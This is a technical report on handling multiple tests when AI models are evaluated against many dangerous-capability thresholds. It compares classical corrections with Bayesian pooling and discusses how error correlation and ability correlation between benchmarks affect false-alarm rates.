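# Correlated AI Benchmarks and Hierarchical Bayesian Pooling as an Alternative to Multiple-Comparison Corrections

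## Testing one AI model against many capability thresholds

The multiple-comparisons problem is that the more tests someone runs on noisy data, the more likely it becomes that at least one gives a striking result by chance. It matters in AI safety because developers now test each new model for many dangerous abilities at once, and a high score can trigger costly safeguards. The classical correction makes every test stricter. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, proposed a Bayesian alternative that puts all the tests into one statistical model, which pulls their noisy estimates towards each other. They argued that this makes a separate correction unnecessary.

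### From thresholds to test scores

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model and a rule for scoring its attempts. A capability threshold is a level of ability in one domain at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards apply. OpenAI's risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has thresholds at two levels, High and Critical, and covers three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI). Anthropic started with a similar design. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause development if it could not have them ready in time. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

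Even a suspected threshold crossing has consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early results that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the tighter controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

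A single score can't show whether a model has reached a threshold worded like that. Developers choose tests as stand-ins and often set a score on each one, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold and this report calls a line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, covers nineteen tests that the company ran itself, not counting two that it was retiring: eight in biology, six in hacking and five in AI research. Four of the biology tests bear on the High level, and Astra scored above the line on three of them. The other four bear on the Critical level, and Astra crossed the line on none. From these results and experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in self-improvement in November,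 according to the company's report as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

### Why the scores are noisy

A test score is an estimate of a model's true ability, which is the average score it would reach over an unlimited supply of tasks of the same kind and unlimited attempts at each. The observed score differs from true ability because the test includes only a sample of the possible tasks, and because a model that picks its words partly at random can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. For a model that solves a share p of n unrelated tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

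The standard error is large when a test has few tasks. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, or 45.5%. The standard error is almost 11 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval (a range from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) runs from about 27% to 65%. Running the same 22 targets again would reduce the error from the model's randomness, but not the error from the choice of targets.

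Capability tests often have few tasks or trials because suitable material is scarce and each run can take hours. OpenAI's test of research debugging uses 41 real bugs that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and there is no large supply of such bugs. A test of model training has twelve tasks, each of which uses a high-end graphics processor for up to five hours. When OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a current web browser, the first success took 29 hours, and adapting the exploit to the official release took 12 more. Outside testers also have little time. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

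Many evaluators ignore the noise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Ten tests of one release

In a hypothetical example, an AI model is given ten tests: four of hacking, three of biology and three of AI research. For simplicity, each test has its own capability threshold, set at a score of 50%. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is what a test of 100 independent tasks gives when the score is near 50%.

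For each test, the null hypothesis is that the model's true ability does not exceed the threshold. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the model's true ability were exactly at the threshold. For example, a score of 60.5% is 2.1 standard errors above the threshold, which gives a p-value of 0.018. This is not the probability that the model is below the threshold, which requires further information given at the end of this section. The tester fixes a significance level α in advance, usually 0.05, and declares the threshold crossed when the p-value is at or below α.

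Testing a model against a threshold can produce a false alarm (Type 1 error), which means declaring the threshold crossed when the model's true ability is below it, or a miss (Type 2 error), which means failing to declare it crossed when the true ability is above it. Which error is worse depends on the consequences of each.

Now suppose that all ten true abilities sit just below their lines, as close as makes no difference. Each test then avoids a false alarm with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, K of them all avoid one with probability (1 − α)^K, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

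1 − (1 − α)^K.

Ten independent tests at α = 0.05 can have as much as a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of producing at least one false alarm. The chance is lower if the model's abilities are far below the thresholds. The corresponding maximum is 34% for eight tests, the number in Gelman and colleagues' example, and 64% for twenty. Dependent tests give a different figure. In a simulation of six comparisons among four models that answered the same questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found a rate of 19%, compared with the 26.5% expected if the tests were independent.

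The family-wise error rate is this probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests, given the true abilities. The false discovery rate is a milder standard. It is the expected share of false alarms among the crossings the tester declares, counted as zero when the tester declares none. A geneticist who screens thousands of genes can accept a list of findings in which one in twenty is wrong. Insisting on no errors at all would leave the list almost empty.

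### Four classical corrections

Here are ten invented results, sorted by p-value, with the limits that two of the corrections below set at α = 0.05.

| Rank | Test | Score (%) | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacking A | 65.0 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | AI research A | 62.8 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Biology A | 61.5 | 0.0107 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
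| 4 | Hacking B | 60.5 | 0.0179 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Hacking C | 58.5 | 0.0446 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Biology B | 56.0 | 0.1151 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | AI research B | 54.0 | 0.2119 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | Hacking D | 51.5 | 0.3821 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | Biology C | 49.0 | 0.5793 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | AI research C | 46.0 | 0.7881 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without any correction the first five results pass.

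The **Bonferroni correction** divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/10 = 0.005. Only Hacking A meets this threshold. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, here 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. This is true however the tests depend on each other.

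The **Šidák correction** sets the significance level for each test so that the family-wise error rate is exactly 0.05 if the tests are independent. For ten tests, that level is 1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.0051, barely looser than Bonferroni's 0.005. Again, only Hacking A passes.

**Holm's procedure** goes down the sorted list and loosens the limit at each step: 0.05/10 for the smallest p-value, 0.05/9 for the next, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Hacking A and AI research A pass, and Biology A fails. Holm's procedure never declares fewer crossings than Bonferroni, and it controls the same error rate despite its looser limits. To see why the error rate is controlled, suppose that m of the abilities are really below their lines. When the tester reaches the first of these on the list, at least m tests remain, including that one, so the limit is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m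 p-values falls below 0.05/m is at most 0.05.

The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** controls the false discovery rate instead. The tester finds the largest k for which the kth p-value on the list is at or below k × 0.05/10, then declares the first k thresholds crossed. Four results pass here. A cut-off of t lets through at most about 10t false alarms, so if t is no more than k × 0.05/10, false alarms make up at most about 5% of the k declared crossings. The basic guarantee is for independent tests, though statisticians have extended the method to some kinds of dependence.

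The same ordering appears in real data. Gelman and colleagues tested the effect of a programme for premature infants separately at eight sites. They found seven significant effects without a correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

Whether to correct for multiple tests would matter for one score in the Astra report. One biology test has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that people rarely write down, and its threshold is the experts' consensus score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 38 out of 60. It also refused many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model, which raises the score to 90%, or 54 out of 60. If the true rate were exactly 80%, a score at least that high would occur about 3% of the time. That is significant for a single test at the 0.05 level, but not after a Bonferroni correction for the four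 High-level biology tests, which lowers the limit to 0.0125. OpenAI just compared the adjusted score with the threshold. The gap between 63% and 90% is the larger uncertainty here, and no correction for multiple tests reduces it.

### What a correction costs in misses

Suppose that the model's true ability on one of the ten tests is 62%, well above the 50% threshold. At α = 0.05, the pass mark is 1.645 standard errors above the threshold, or 58.2%. Scores scatter around 62% with a standard error of 5 points, so the chance of a miss, meaning a score below the pass mark, is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction raises the pass mark to 2.576 standard errors above the threshold, or 62.9%, which is higher than the model's true ability. The chance of a miss rises to 57%. To bring it back down to 23%, the tester would need about 193 tasks instead of 100 in each of the ten tests, since nobody knows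 beforehand where the model is strong.

With very little data, a multiple-comparison correction can make it impossible to detect a real effect. *Language Unalignability* (2026) compares translation methods across nine models by the sign of each model's difference. Nine signs can combine in 2^9 = 512 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/512. Holm's procedure over sixteen comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by sixteen, which gives 0.0625. No result could have passed at 0.05, so the paper reports estimates and intervals without claiming significance. Arawjo warns against overly conservative family-wise corrections in small AI evaluations, though the software accompanying Arawjo's paper applies a correction when it compares several models.

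### A leaderboard under Holm's procedure

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) used these methods to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on MMLU, an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. This analysis compared models with each other on a single benchmark rather than testing one model against many thresholds, but the arithmetic of multiple tests is the same. Nine models make 36 pairs, and Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to all of them, reasoning that a ranking implies every one of those comparisons.

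Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, those of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Each had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, because Holm's procedure does not allow an adjusted p-value to be lower than the one before it on the list. A gap of 1.5 points was easily significant. The unadjusted p-values for the three smaller gaps are roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would have been significant without a correction or under Benjamini–Hochberg. The finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were indistinguishable on this exam therefore depends on which error rate is controlled as well as on the data.

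It also depends on a limitation that Chandrahas points out, which is that only the overall scores were public, so the analysis could not compare the models question by question. That comparison is normally more sensitive because some questions are hard for every model, and it might have separated some of the three pairs. Still, the exam had 14,042 questions, and a hacking test with 22 targets is far too small to detect a difference of one or two points.

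### Prior, posterior and credible interval

All these methods treat the true ability as a fixed unknown and assign probabilities only to the scores, whereas Bayesian statistics also assigns probabilities to the ability itself. The prior is a probability distribution for the ability before the test, and the posterior is the distribution after it. To get the posterior, the tester multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed score at each possible ability, then rescales the result so that it adds up to one. Suppose the prior for Hacking A is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The score of 65%, with its standard error of 5 points, then gives a posterior centred on 62% with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true ability with 95% probability according to the posterior, and in this case it runs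 from 53% to 71%. The probability that the ability exceeds the line is 99.6%. A p-value does not provide this probability, but the figure is only as reliable as the prior. The prior in this example is simply assumed, but in the multilevel model that Gelman and colleagues recommend, the tester estimates it from the results of all ten tests.

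## Two kinds of correlation, and what each does to a correction

Researchers often say that the Bonferroni correction assumes independent tests and is therefore too strict when the tests measure related things. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, a biology paper from August 2026, makes this argument about estimates of biological age, many of which rely on the same DNA sites. The argument may seem to apply to AI too. A model that does well on one hacking test usually does well on the next, so ten tests may seem to amount to only three or four.

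The correction works under any kind of dependence, although Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, describe the contrary view as a popular belief. The correction can still be stricter than necessary, depending on why the scores are correlated, but correlation due to shared ability does not make it so.

### Ability correlation and error correlation

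Let θ_j be a model's true ability on benchmark j, and let X_j be its score, which is θ_j plus a chance error. Ability correlation means that models truly better at one benchmark tend to be truly better at another, so θ_j and θ_k are correlated across a population of models. Error correlation means that the chance errors in one model's two scores tend to have the same sign, so X_j and X_k would be correlated if both benchmarks were run many times on that model with its abilities fixed.

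A plot of published scores with one dot per model mixes the two. If the errors average out to zero for every model, the law of total covariance separates them:

Cov(X_j, X_k) = Cov(θ_j, θ_k) + E[Cov(X_j, X_k | θ)]

Here θ is all of one model's true abilities, and E is an average over models. Cov(θ_j, θ_k) comes from differences between models, and Cov(X_j, X_k | θ) comes from errors shared by two tests of the same model.

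Suppose that models' true abilities on two tests each have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8. Each score also includes an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The covariance of the abilities is 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80, and the scores have the same covariance because the errors are independent. Each score has a variance of 10² + 5² = 125, so the correlation between the scores is 80/125 = 0.64. A plot of the scores would show a clear upward slope, even though the error correlation is zero.

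The family-wise error rate is a probability over repeated tests of the same model, with its true abilities held fixed. Cov(θ_j, θ_k) measures how abilities vary together across models, so it doesn't affect this rate. Only error correlation can make Bonferroni stricter than it needs to be.

### How much stricter

Take the ten tests of the previous section, with every true ability at its line and a Bonferroni correction at 0.05. The pass mark is c = 2.576 standard errors above the line. Suppose that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Errors of this kind are the sum of a part Z that all ten tests share and a part ε_j that belongs to test j alone, each with a standard normal distribution:

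error_j = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · ε_j

For any particular value z of the shared part, the ten results are independent, and each stays below the pass mark with probability Φ((c − √ρ · z)/√(1 − ρ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over z, with φ as the normal density, gives

FWER(ρ) = 1 − ∫ φ(z) [Φ((c − √ρ · z)/√(1 − ρ))]^10 dz.

The table shows the result of integrating this numerically, the pass mark that would bring the rate to exactly 0.05, and the chance that a model with a true ability of 62% would fall short of that mark. With Bonferroni, the pass mark is always 62.9%, and such a model has a 57% chance of falling short.

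| Error correlation | Family-wise rate under Bonferroni | Pass mark for a rate of exactly 0.05 | Chance of a miss at that pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 62.8% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 62.2% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 60.4% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 58.2% | 23% |

At a correlation of 1, the ten tests all give the same result, so they pass or fail together. Even at 0.5, where the tests share a lot of error, Bonferroni sets the pass mark only about half a point higher than necessary.

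Bonferroni becomes more conservative as the number of positively correlated tests grows. Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, proved that with very many equally correlated tests the family-wise rate under Bonferroni is at most α(1 − ρ). *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) strengthened this result by showing that the rate tends to zero for any positive ρ as the number of tests grows. These theorems are a poor guide to a set of ten tests, because at α = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.5 the bound would give 0.025, well below the true rate of 0.036. Dey (2021), in *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions*, simulated smaller families at that correlation and found a rate of 0.0265 for 100 tests and 0.0198 for 500. According to Dey, the rate gets close to zero only with something like 100 million tests.

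*Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal* (Das and Bhandari, 2020) shows in simulations that the family-wise error rate is a concave function of the correlation when there are few tests. The rate falls slowly at first and steeply as the correlation nears 1, so a moderate error correlation lowers it only a little.

### Where error correlation comes from

When every test has its own tasks and its own runs, the errors are independent. Even if every model is either good at all ten tests or bad at all ten, the family-wise error rate with true abilities exactly at their thresholds is still 1 − 0.995^10 = 0.049. Shared abilities therefore do not make Bonferroni too strict for tests like these.

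A developer might instead compare one score with two thresholds, say High at 50% and Critical at 65%, on the same hundred tasks. Both comparisons then have the same error, so the error correlation is 1 and the tester needs no correction. If the true ability is below 50%, any score that gives a false alarm at the Critical threshold also gives one at the High threshold, so the chance of at least one false alarm is the chance at the High threshold, which is at most 0.05. If the true ability is between the two thresholds, only the Critical threshold can give a false alarm. Bonferroni would still move each pass mark from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors above its threshold. For a model with a true ability of 62%, this unnecessary correction raises the chance of missing the High threshold from 23% to about 33%.

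Shared test software can also correlate errors, and this correlation is less welcome because it can make misses much more common. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unnoticed fault takes 10 points off every score. The errors on any two tests then have a correlation of about 0.26. The family-wise error rate falls slightly, to 0.044, because a faulty run almost never produces a false alarm. But if the true ability is 62% on all ten tests, the chance that Bonferroni misses all ten rises from 0.4% with independent errors to about 9% with the possible fault. The family-wise error rate does not reflect this increase because it does not count misses.

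A fault that adds 10 points to every score causes more false alarms. If it also has a 10% chance of occurring, the family-wise error rate under Bonferroni rises to 14%. Bonferroni works under any dependence between tests, but only if each p-value is correct on its own. Here, each test gives a false alarm 3.3% of the time instead of 0.5%.

Reusing the same tasks at successive releases also creates error correlation. If the sampled tasks are easy, every release scores above its true ability. The correlation is larger when the tasks differ more in difficulty. Suppose a release solves half of all possible tasks with 90% probability and the other half with 10%, and the next release has the same probability of solving each task. With one attempt at each task, the variance per task is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the choice of task and 0.09 from the model's randomness. The error correlation between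 the two releases is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. For ten such releases, all with their true ability at the line, the family-wise rate under Bonferroni is about 0.03.

If one release crosses the threshold through luck in which tasks were drawn, the next is likely to cross it too, so the second crossing only weakly confirms the first. New tasks would remove this shared luck. More runs of the old tasks would average out only the models' randomness, which would push the error correlation towards 1.

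Errors can also be correlated within a single test, and ignoring this makes Bonferroni too lenient instead of too strict. Tasks often come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets several of them wrong. The usual, naive formula for the standard error treats the tasks as unrelated and gives too small a figure. In simulations with 250 clusters, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* found that the correct standard error averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one, depending on how strongly the questions in a cluster were related. Even at 1.4, a Bonferroni pass mark of 2.576 naive standard errors is only 1.84 correct standard errors above the line. Ten separate tests with this flaw would have a family-wise error rate of about 28%. A tester who worries that Bonferroni is too strict should probably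 check the standard errors first.

### Resampling the largest result

If tests do share errors, a tester can safely use a less strict cut-off by working out how the smallest p-value behaves when there is nothing to find. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a resampling method for this in a 1993 book. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) explains how it works. The data form a table with a column for each subject, a row for each test and one more row of labels, such as patient or healthy control. The analyst shuffles the labels among the subjects but keeps each subject's results together. This breaks any link between labels and results but preserves the dependence between tests. The analyst then recalculates all the p-values, records the smallest, and repeats the shuffle many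 times. The cut-off is the largest value for which no more than 5% of the shuffles give a smallest p-value at or below it.

To compare two AI models on several measures, an analyst can swap the models' results on randomly chosen tasks, making the same swaps for every measure. To test scores against a fixed score threshold, where there are no model labels to swap, the analyst can shift the scores so that their average equals the threshold, then resample the tasks, using the same resample for any tests that share tasks. Both methods use only the errors of the models under test, so ability correlation doesn't affect the result. With ten separate sets of tasks, the significance cut-off would be close to the Šidák level of 0.0051, which is almost no improvement on Bonferroni's 0.005.

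Shuffling the labels makes every null hypothesis true, so the method controls the error rate when there are no real effects. This is called weak control. The family-wise standard requires strong control, which means that the error rate stays within its limit whichever effects are real. Westfall–Young resampling provides strong control under subset pivotality, the condition that the joint distribution of the p-values for the true null hypotheses does not depend on whether the other null hypotheses are true.

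Meinshausen and colleagues proved that, when real effects are rare and dependence is confined to small blocks of tests, the resampled cut-off approaches the best single cut-off an analyst could choose if they already knew the dependence, as the number of tests grows. They give an extreme example with B blocks, perfect dependence inside each block and none between them. The best cut-off is then 1 − (1 − α)^(1/B), or roughly α/B. If the ten tests in the running example formed three such blocks (hacking, biology and AI research), the cut-off would be 0.017 instead of 0.005.

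### The effective number of tests

An approach that takes less computation is to estimate how many independent tests the correlated ones are equivalent to, then divide 0.05 by that number. Geneticists have developed several formulas for this because they test thousands of neighbouring DNA variants that people tend to inherit together. Some formulas use the correlations directly, but many use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For k tests, there are k eigenvalues, which add up to k. They all equal 1 when the tests are uncorrelated, and when the tests are identical, one equals k and the rest equal 0.

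The best known is due to Cheverud and to Nyholt, who published it in 2004 as a simple replacement for slow resampling:

k_eff = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k)

Var(λ) is the sample variance of the eigenvalues. If every pair of the k tests has correlation ρ, one eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)ρ and the other k − 1 are all 1 − ρ. Their variance is kρ², so the formula reduces to 1 + (k − 1)(1 − ρ²). For ten tests, this gives 7.75 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.71 at 0.9.

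Other formulas use the eigenvalues differently. Li and Ji's adds up the fractional parts of the eigenvalues, plus 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1. Gao's counts how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to exceed a set share of the total, usually 99.5%. Galwey's squares the sum of the eigenvalues' square roots and divides the result by the sum of the eigenvalues. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers* uses a rule similar to Gao's, with a 90% threshold. The table applies all five to the ten-test example. The table's exact figure is 0.05 divided by the per-test significance level that makes the family-wise rate exactly 0.05.

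| Error correlation | Exact | Nyholt | Li and Ji | Gao | Galwey | 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.75 | 6 | 10 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.71 | 2 | 10 | 3.4 | 1 |

Nyholt's formula does well here and is slightly conservative. Gao's makes no adjustment for the correlation. Li and Ji's gives too small an effective number of tests, which lets the family-wise rate rise to about 0.057 and 0.064. Its estimate also changes in jumps, dropping from 7 to 6 as the correlation goes from 0.44 to 0.45. The 90% rule counts ten tests with a correlation of 0.9 as a single test, so the tester makes no correction and has about a 12% chance of a false alarm.

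These formulas also disagree on real data. Cinar and Viechtbauer applied four of them to a gene with 23 variants and got 20, 18, 15 and 13 effective tests. The gene was significant at 0.05 only with the two lower numbers. They also simulated studies of 30,910 genes with no real effects. With Li and Ji's number, Bonferroni's error rate was right on average, but it varied more from gene to gene and was well above 5% for some. By contrast, *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that Li and Ji's method agreed well with its own simulations, so a formula's performance seems to depend on the pattern of correlations.

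Nyholt's formula can overcorrect when the correlations are uneven. Nicodemus, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Comparison of type I error for multiple test corrections*, simulated 1,000 family studies of 20 DNA variants with no real effects. At moderate correlation, the formula gave between 18.3 and 19.3 effective tests and a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the same as Bonferroni and below the 5% target. At high correlation, its rate was 3.3%, closer to the target than Bonferroni's 1.8%. Two other methods, which counted blocks of linked variants, exceeded the target, with rates of 8.4% and 8.9%.

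More fundamentally, no single effective number exists. The smallest of n independent p-values follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and n. Using an effective number assumes that the smallest of k dependent p-values follows the same curve for some smaller n. *A genome-wide scan statistic framework for whole-genome sequence data analysis* notes that theory does not guarantee this assumption and that the error rate can rise when it fails. It fails in the ten-test example, where at an error correlation of 0.9 the exact effective number is 2.6 for a family-wise rate of 0.05 but about 4 for a rate of 0.001. A formula based on the correlation matrix alone gives the same number for both rates.

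In AI evaluations, the most likely mistake is to use the wrong correlation matrix. Correlations across models in published benchmark scores are mostly ability correlations. Suppose a tester enters the 0.64 from the example above, where the errors were independent, into Nyholt's formula for ten tests. The formula gives 6.3 effective tests, and the true family-wise error rate becomes 7.6%. With an observed correlation of 0.9, it would be 17%. The ageing study may have a similar problem. Its argument rests partly on DNA sites that several measures share, which could well produce shared errors, and partly on similar treatments having similar effects on the body. Similar true effects do not make the errors correlated unless the treatments were also tried on the same people.

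### Comparing several models on the same questions

Error correlation is unavoidable when evaluators compare models with each other, because the comparisons overlap. Comparing A with B and A with C includes the error in A's score both times. If the models' scores are equally noisy, the two differences have an error correlation of 0.5. This is why the six comparisons among four models in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* had a family-wise error rate of 0.192 rather than the 0.265 expected from independent comparisons.

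Its author, Mandujano Reyes, ran 2,000 simulated evaluations with 400 shared questions each. The chance of success on a question had a correlation of 0.5 between models, which the paper gives as part of the reason for the lower rate. But luck with the shared questions cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, so the overlap between comparisons is enough to explain the result. The standard formula for the range of four independent normal averages gives a rate of about 0.20, within the simulation's margin of error. Bonferroni reduced the rate to 0.042, slightly below the permitted 0.05.

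The same paper has real data from six open models of about seven billion parameters each, which all answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three still did with Bonferroni or Holm. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores was 1.28 points when the analysis matched their answers question by question, compared with about 1.6 if the scores had been independent. This implies an error correlation of roughly 0.35 between two models' scores, which is a useful reference point for developers who reuse tasks, although these models are small and old. Ten tests with that much shared error would have a family-wise error rate of about 0.04 under Bonferroni.

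Arawjo's study of small AI evaluations covers much more ground. Arawjo compared eleven strategies, including no correction, on simulated results for 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts, with between 15 and 1,000 shared items. The scores were pass or fail, continuous, or ratings from 1 to 5, with many different distributions, and each setting had 500 repetitions. The simulations measured the family-wise error rate when all the models were equally good. They also measured power, defined here as how often the best model came out significantly different from every other. These are some of the results for continuous scores:

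| Method | Family-wise rate, 3 models | Family-wise rate, 20 models | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.042 | 0.023 | 39.3% |
| Holm | 0.042 | 0.023 | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 0.042 | 0.023 | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 0.046 | 0.034 | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 0.050 | 0.048 | 41.6% |

Bonferroni became stricter as the number of models rose. Twenty models make 190 pairs, but all the comparisons come from only twenty scores. Romano–Wolf, another resampling method, finds a cut-off for the largest result, sets aside the comparisons that pass, and repeats the process for the rest. Shaffer's procedure loosens Holm's limits by using logic rather than the error correlation. If models A and B truly differ, C cannot equal both of them.

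Using error correlation adds little power. Shaffer's procedure found the best model as often as either resampling method, and Bonferroni was only about two percentage points behind. Resampling was also unreliable on small tests. With ten items from real pass-or-fail benchmarks, Romano–Wolf had a family-wise error rate of 0.078. Westfall–Young reached 0.069 on simulated pass-or-fail data with 50 items. On continuous scores, it took about 40 times as long as Romano–Wolf. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for tests with at least 30 items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller tests, or whenever any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. By that rule, a hacking test with 22 targets is too small for resampling.

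Correlation explains only part of the strictness in these simulations. On pass-or-fail data with 15 items, Bonferroni's family-wise error rate was just 0.002. With so few items, only a few p-values are possible, and most of them are far from the limit.

### What ability correlation does change

Ability correlation affects which combinations of true abilities are plausible. If it is strong, a model is unlikely to be far above the line on one hacking test and far below it on all the others. Ability correlation therefore changes the error rate averaged over models, which is not the family-wise error rate.

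Suppose that each of a model's ten abilities is either just below its line or far below it, with equal probability, and that the tester makes no correction. If the abilities are independent, the average chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975^10 = 22%. If each model's abilities are either all just below their lines or all far below them, half of the models have a 40% chance and the other half have almost none, so the average is 20%. The average barely changes, but a developer whose model is in the first half still faces a 40% chance. Controlling the family-wise error rate means limiting this chance for every model, whatever its abilities, so information about typical models cannot loosen the limit.

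The correlation between a model's true abilities on different tests can greatly change what a tester should believe about one result. Suppose that a model's true ability on each of three tests is either 45% or 55%, with equal probability, and the threshold is 50%. The model scores 58.5% on one test and 44% on each of the other two, with a standard error of 5 points on each score. If the three abilities are independent, the two low scores are irrelevant to the high one, and the probability that the model's true ability on the high-scoring test is above the threshold is 97%. If the three abilities are always the same, the low scores are evidence that this ability is below the threshold, and the probability drops to 20%.

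In both cases, the p-value for the high score is 0.045 and Bonferroni multiplies it by three. Adjusting for error correlation would not distinguish the cases either, because the errors are independent in both. The difference between 97% and 20% comes entirely from the prior. Perfect ability correlation is an extreme assumption, and a realistic prior needs an estimate of how strongly abilities on different benchmarks are correlated.

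## Estimating how strongly AI benchmarks are correlated

To estimate ability correlation, a researcher collects scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then correlates the columns. Here is an invented table, with each score's rank in brackets (1 is the lowest).

| Model | Released | Hacking score | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 12% (1) | 48% (3) |
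| B | 2024 | 20% (2) | 31% (1) |
| C | 2024 | 27% (3) | 40% (2) |
| D | 2026 | 45% (4) | 62% (4) |
| E | 2026 | 60% (5) | 71% (5) |

Researchers often correlate the ranks instead of the scores, because scores level off near 0% and 100% and two benchmarks rarely rise together in a straight line. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

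r = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences in this table add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

That is close to what real benchmarks show. The research group Epoch AI took a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the pairs. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One passage of Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures, but Epoch concludes that correlations are nearly as high between categories as within them, which only makes sense if 0.79 is the within-category median. The write-up also gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, with the same overall median of 0.73.

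### One dimension or several

If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all the others, a single number per model might summarise the whole table. Principal component analysis tests this by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance in scores. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even (0.19 to 0.30), so it works as a measure of general capability.

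The first component's share of the variance, one half, is lower than the rank correlations would imply. For k benchmarks that all have the same correlation ρ, the share is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With 15 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, that would be 75%. A share of one half corresponds to a typical correlation of a little under 0.5. The two analyses used different data, which probably explains some of the gap. The component analysis covered only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and Epoch filled in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models.

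Epoch then used parallel analysis to compare the components with those from random tables of the same shape. Only the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce, and the second was borderline. The second component gave positive weights to computer-use and agentic tasks, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard maths. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) supports this pattern with later data. It found that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general level predicted, although the shortfall in maths may be narrowing.

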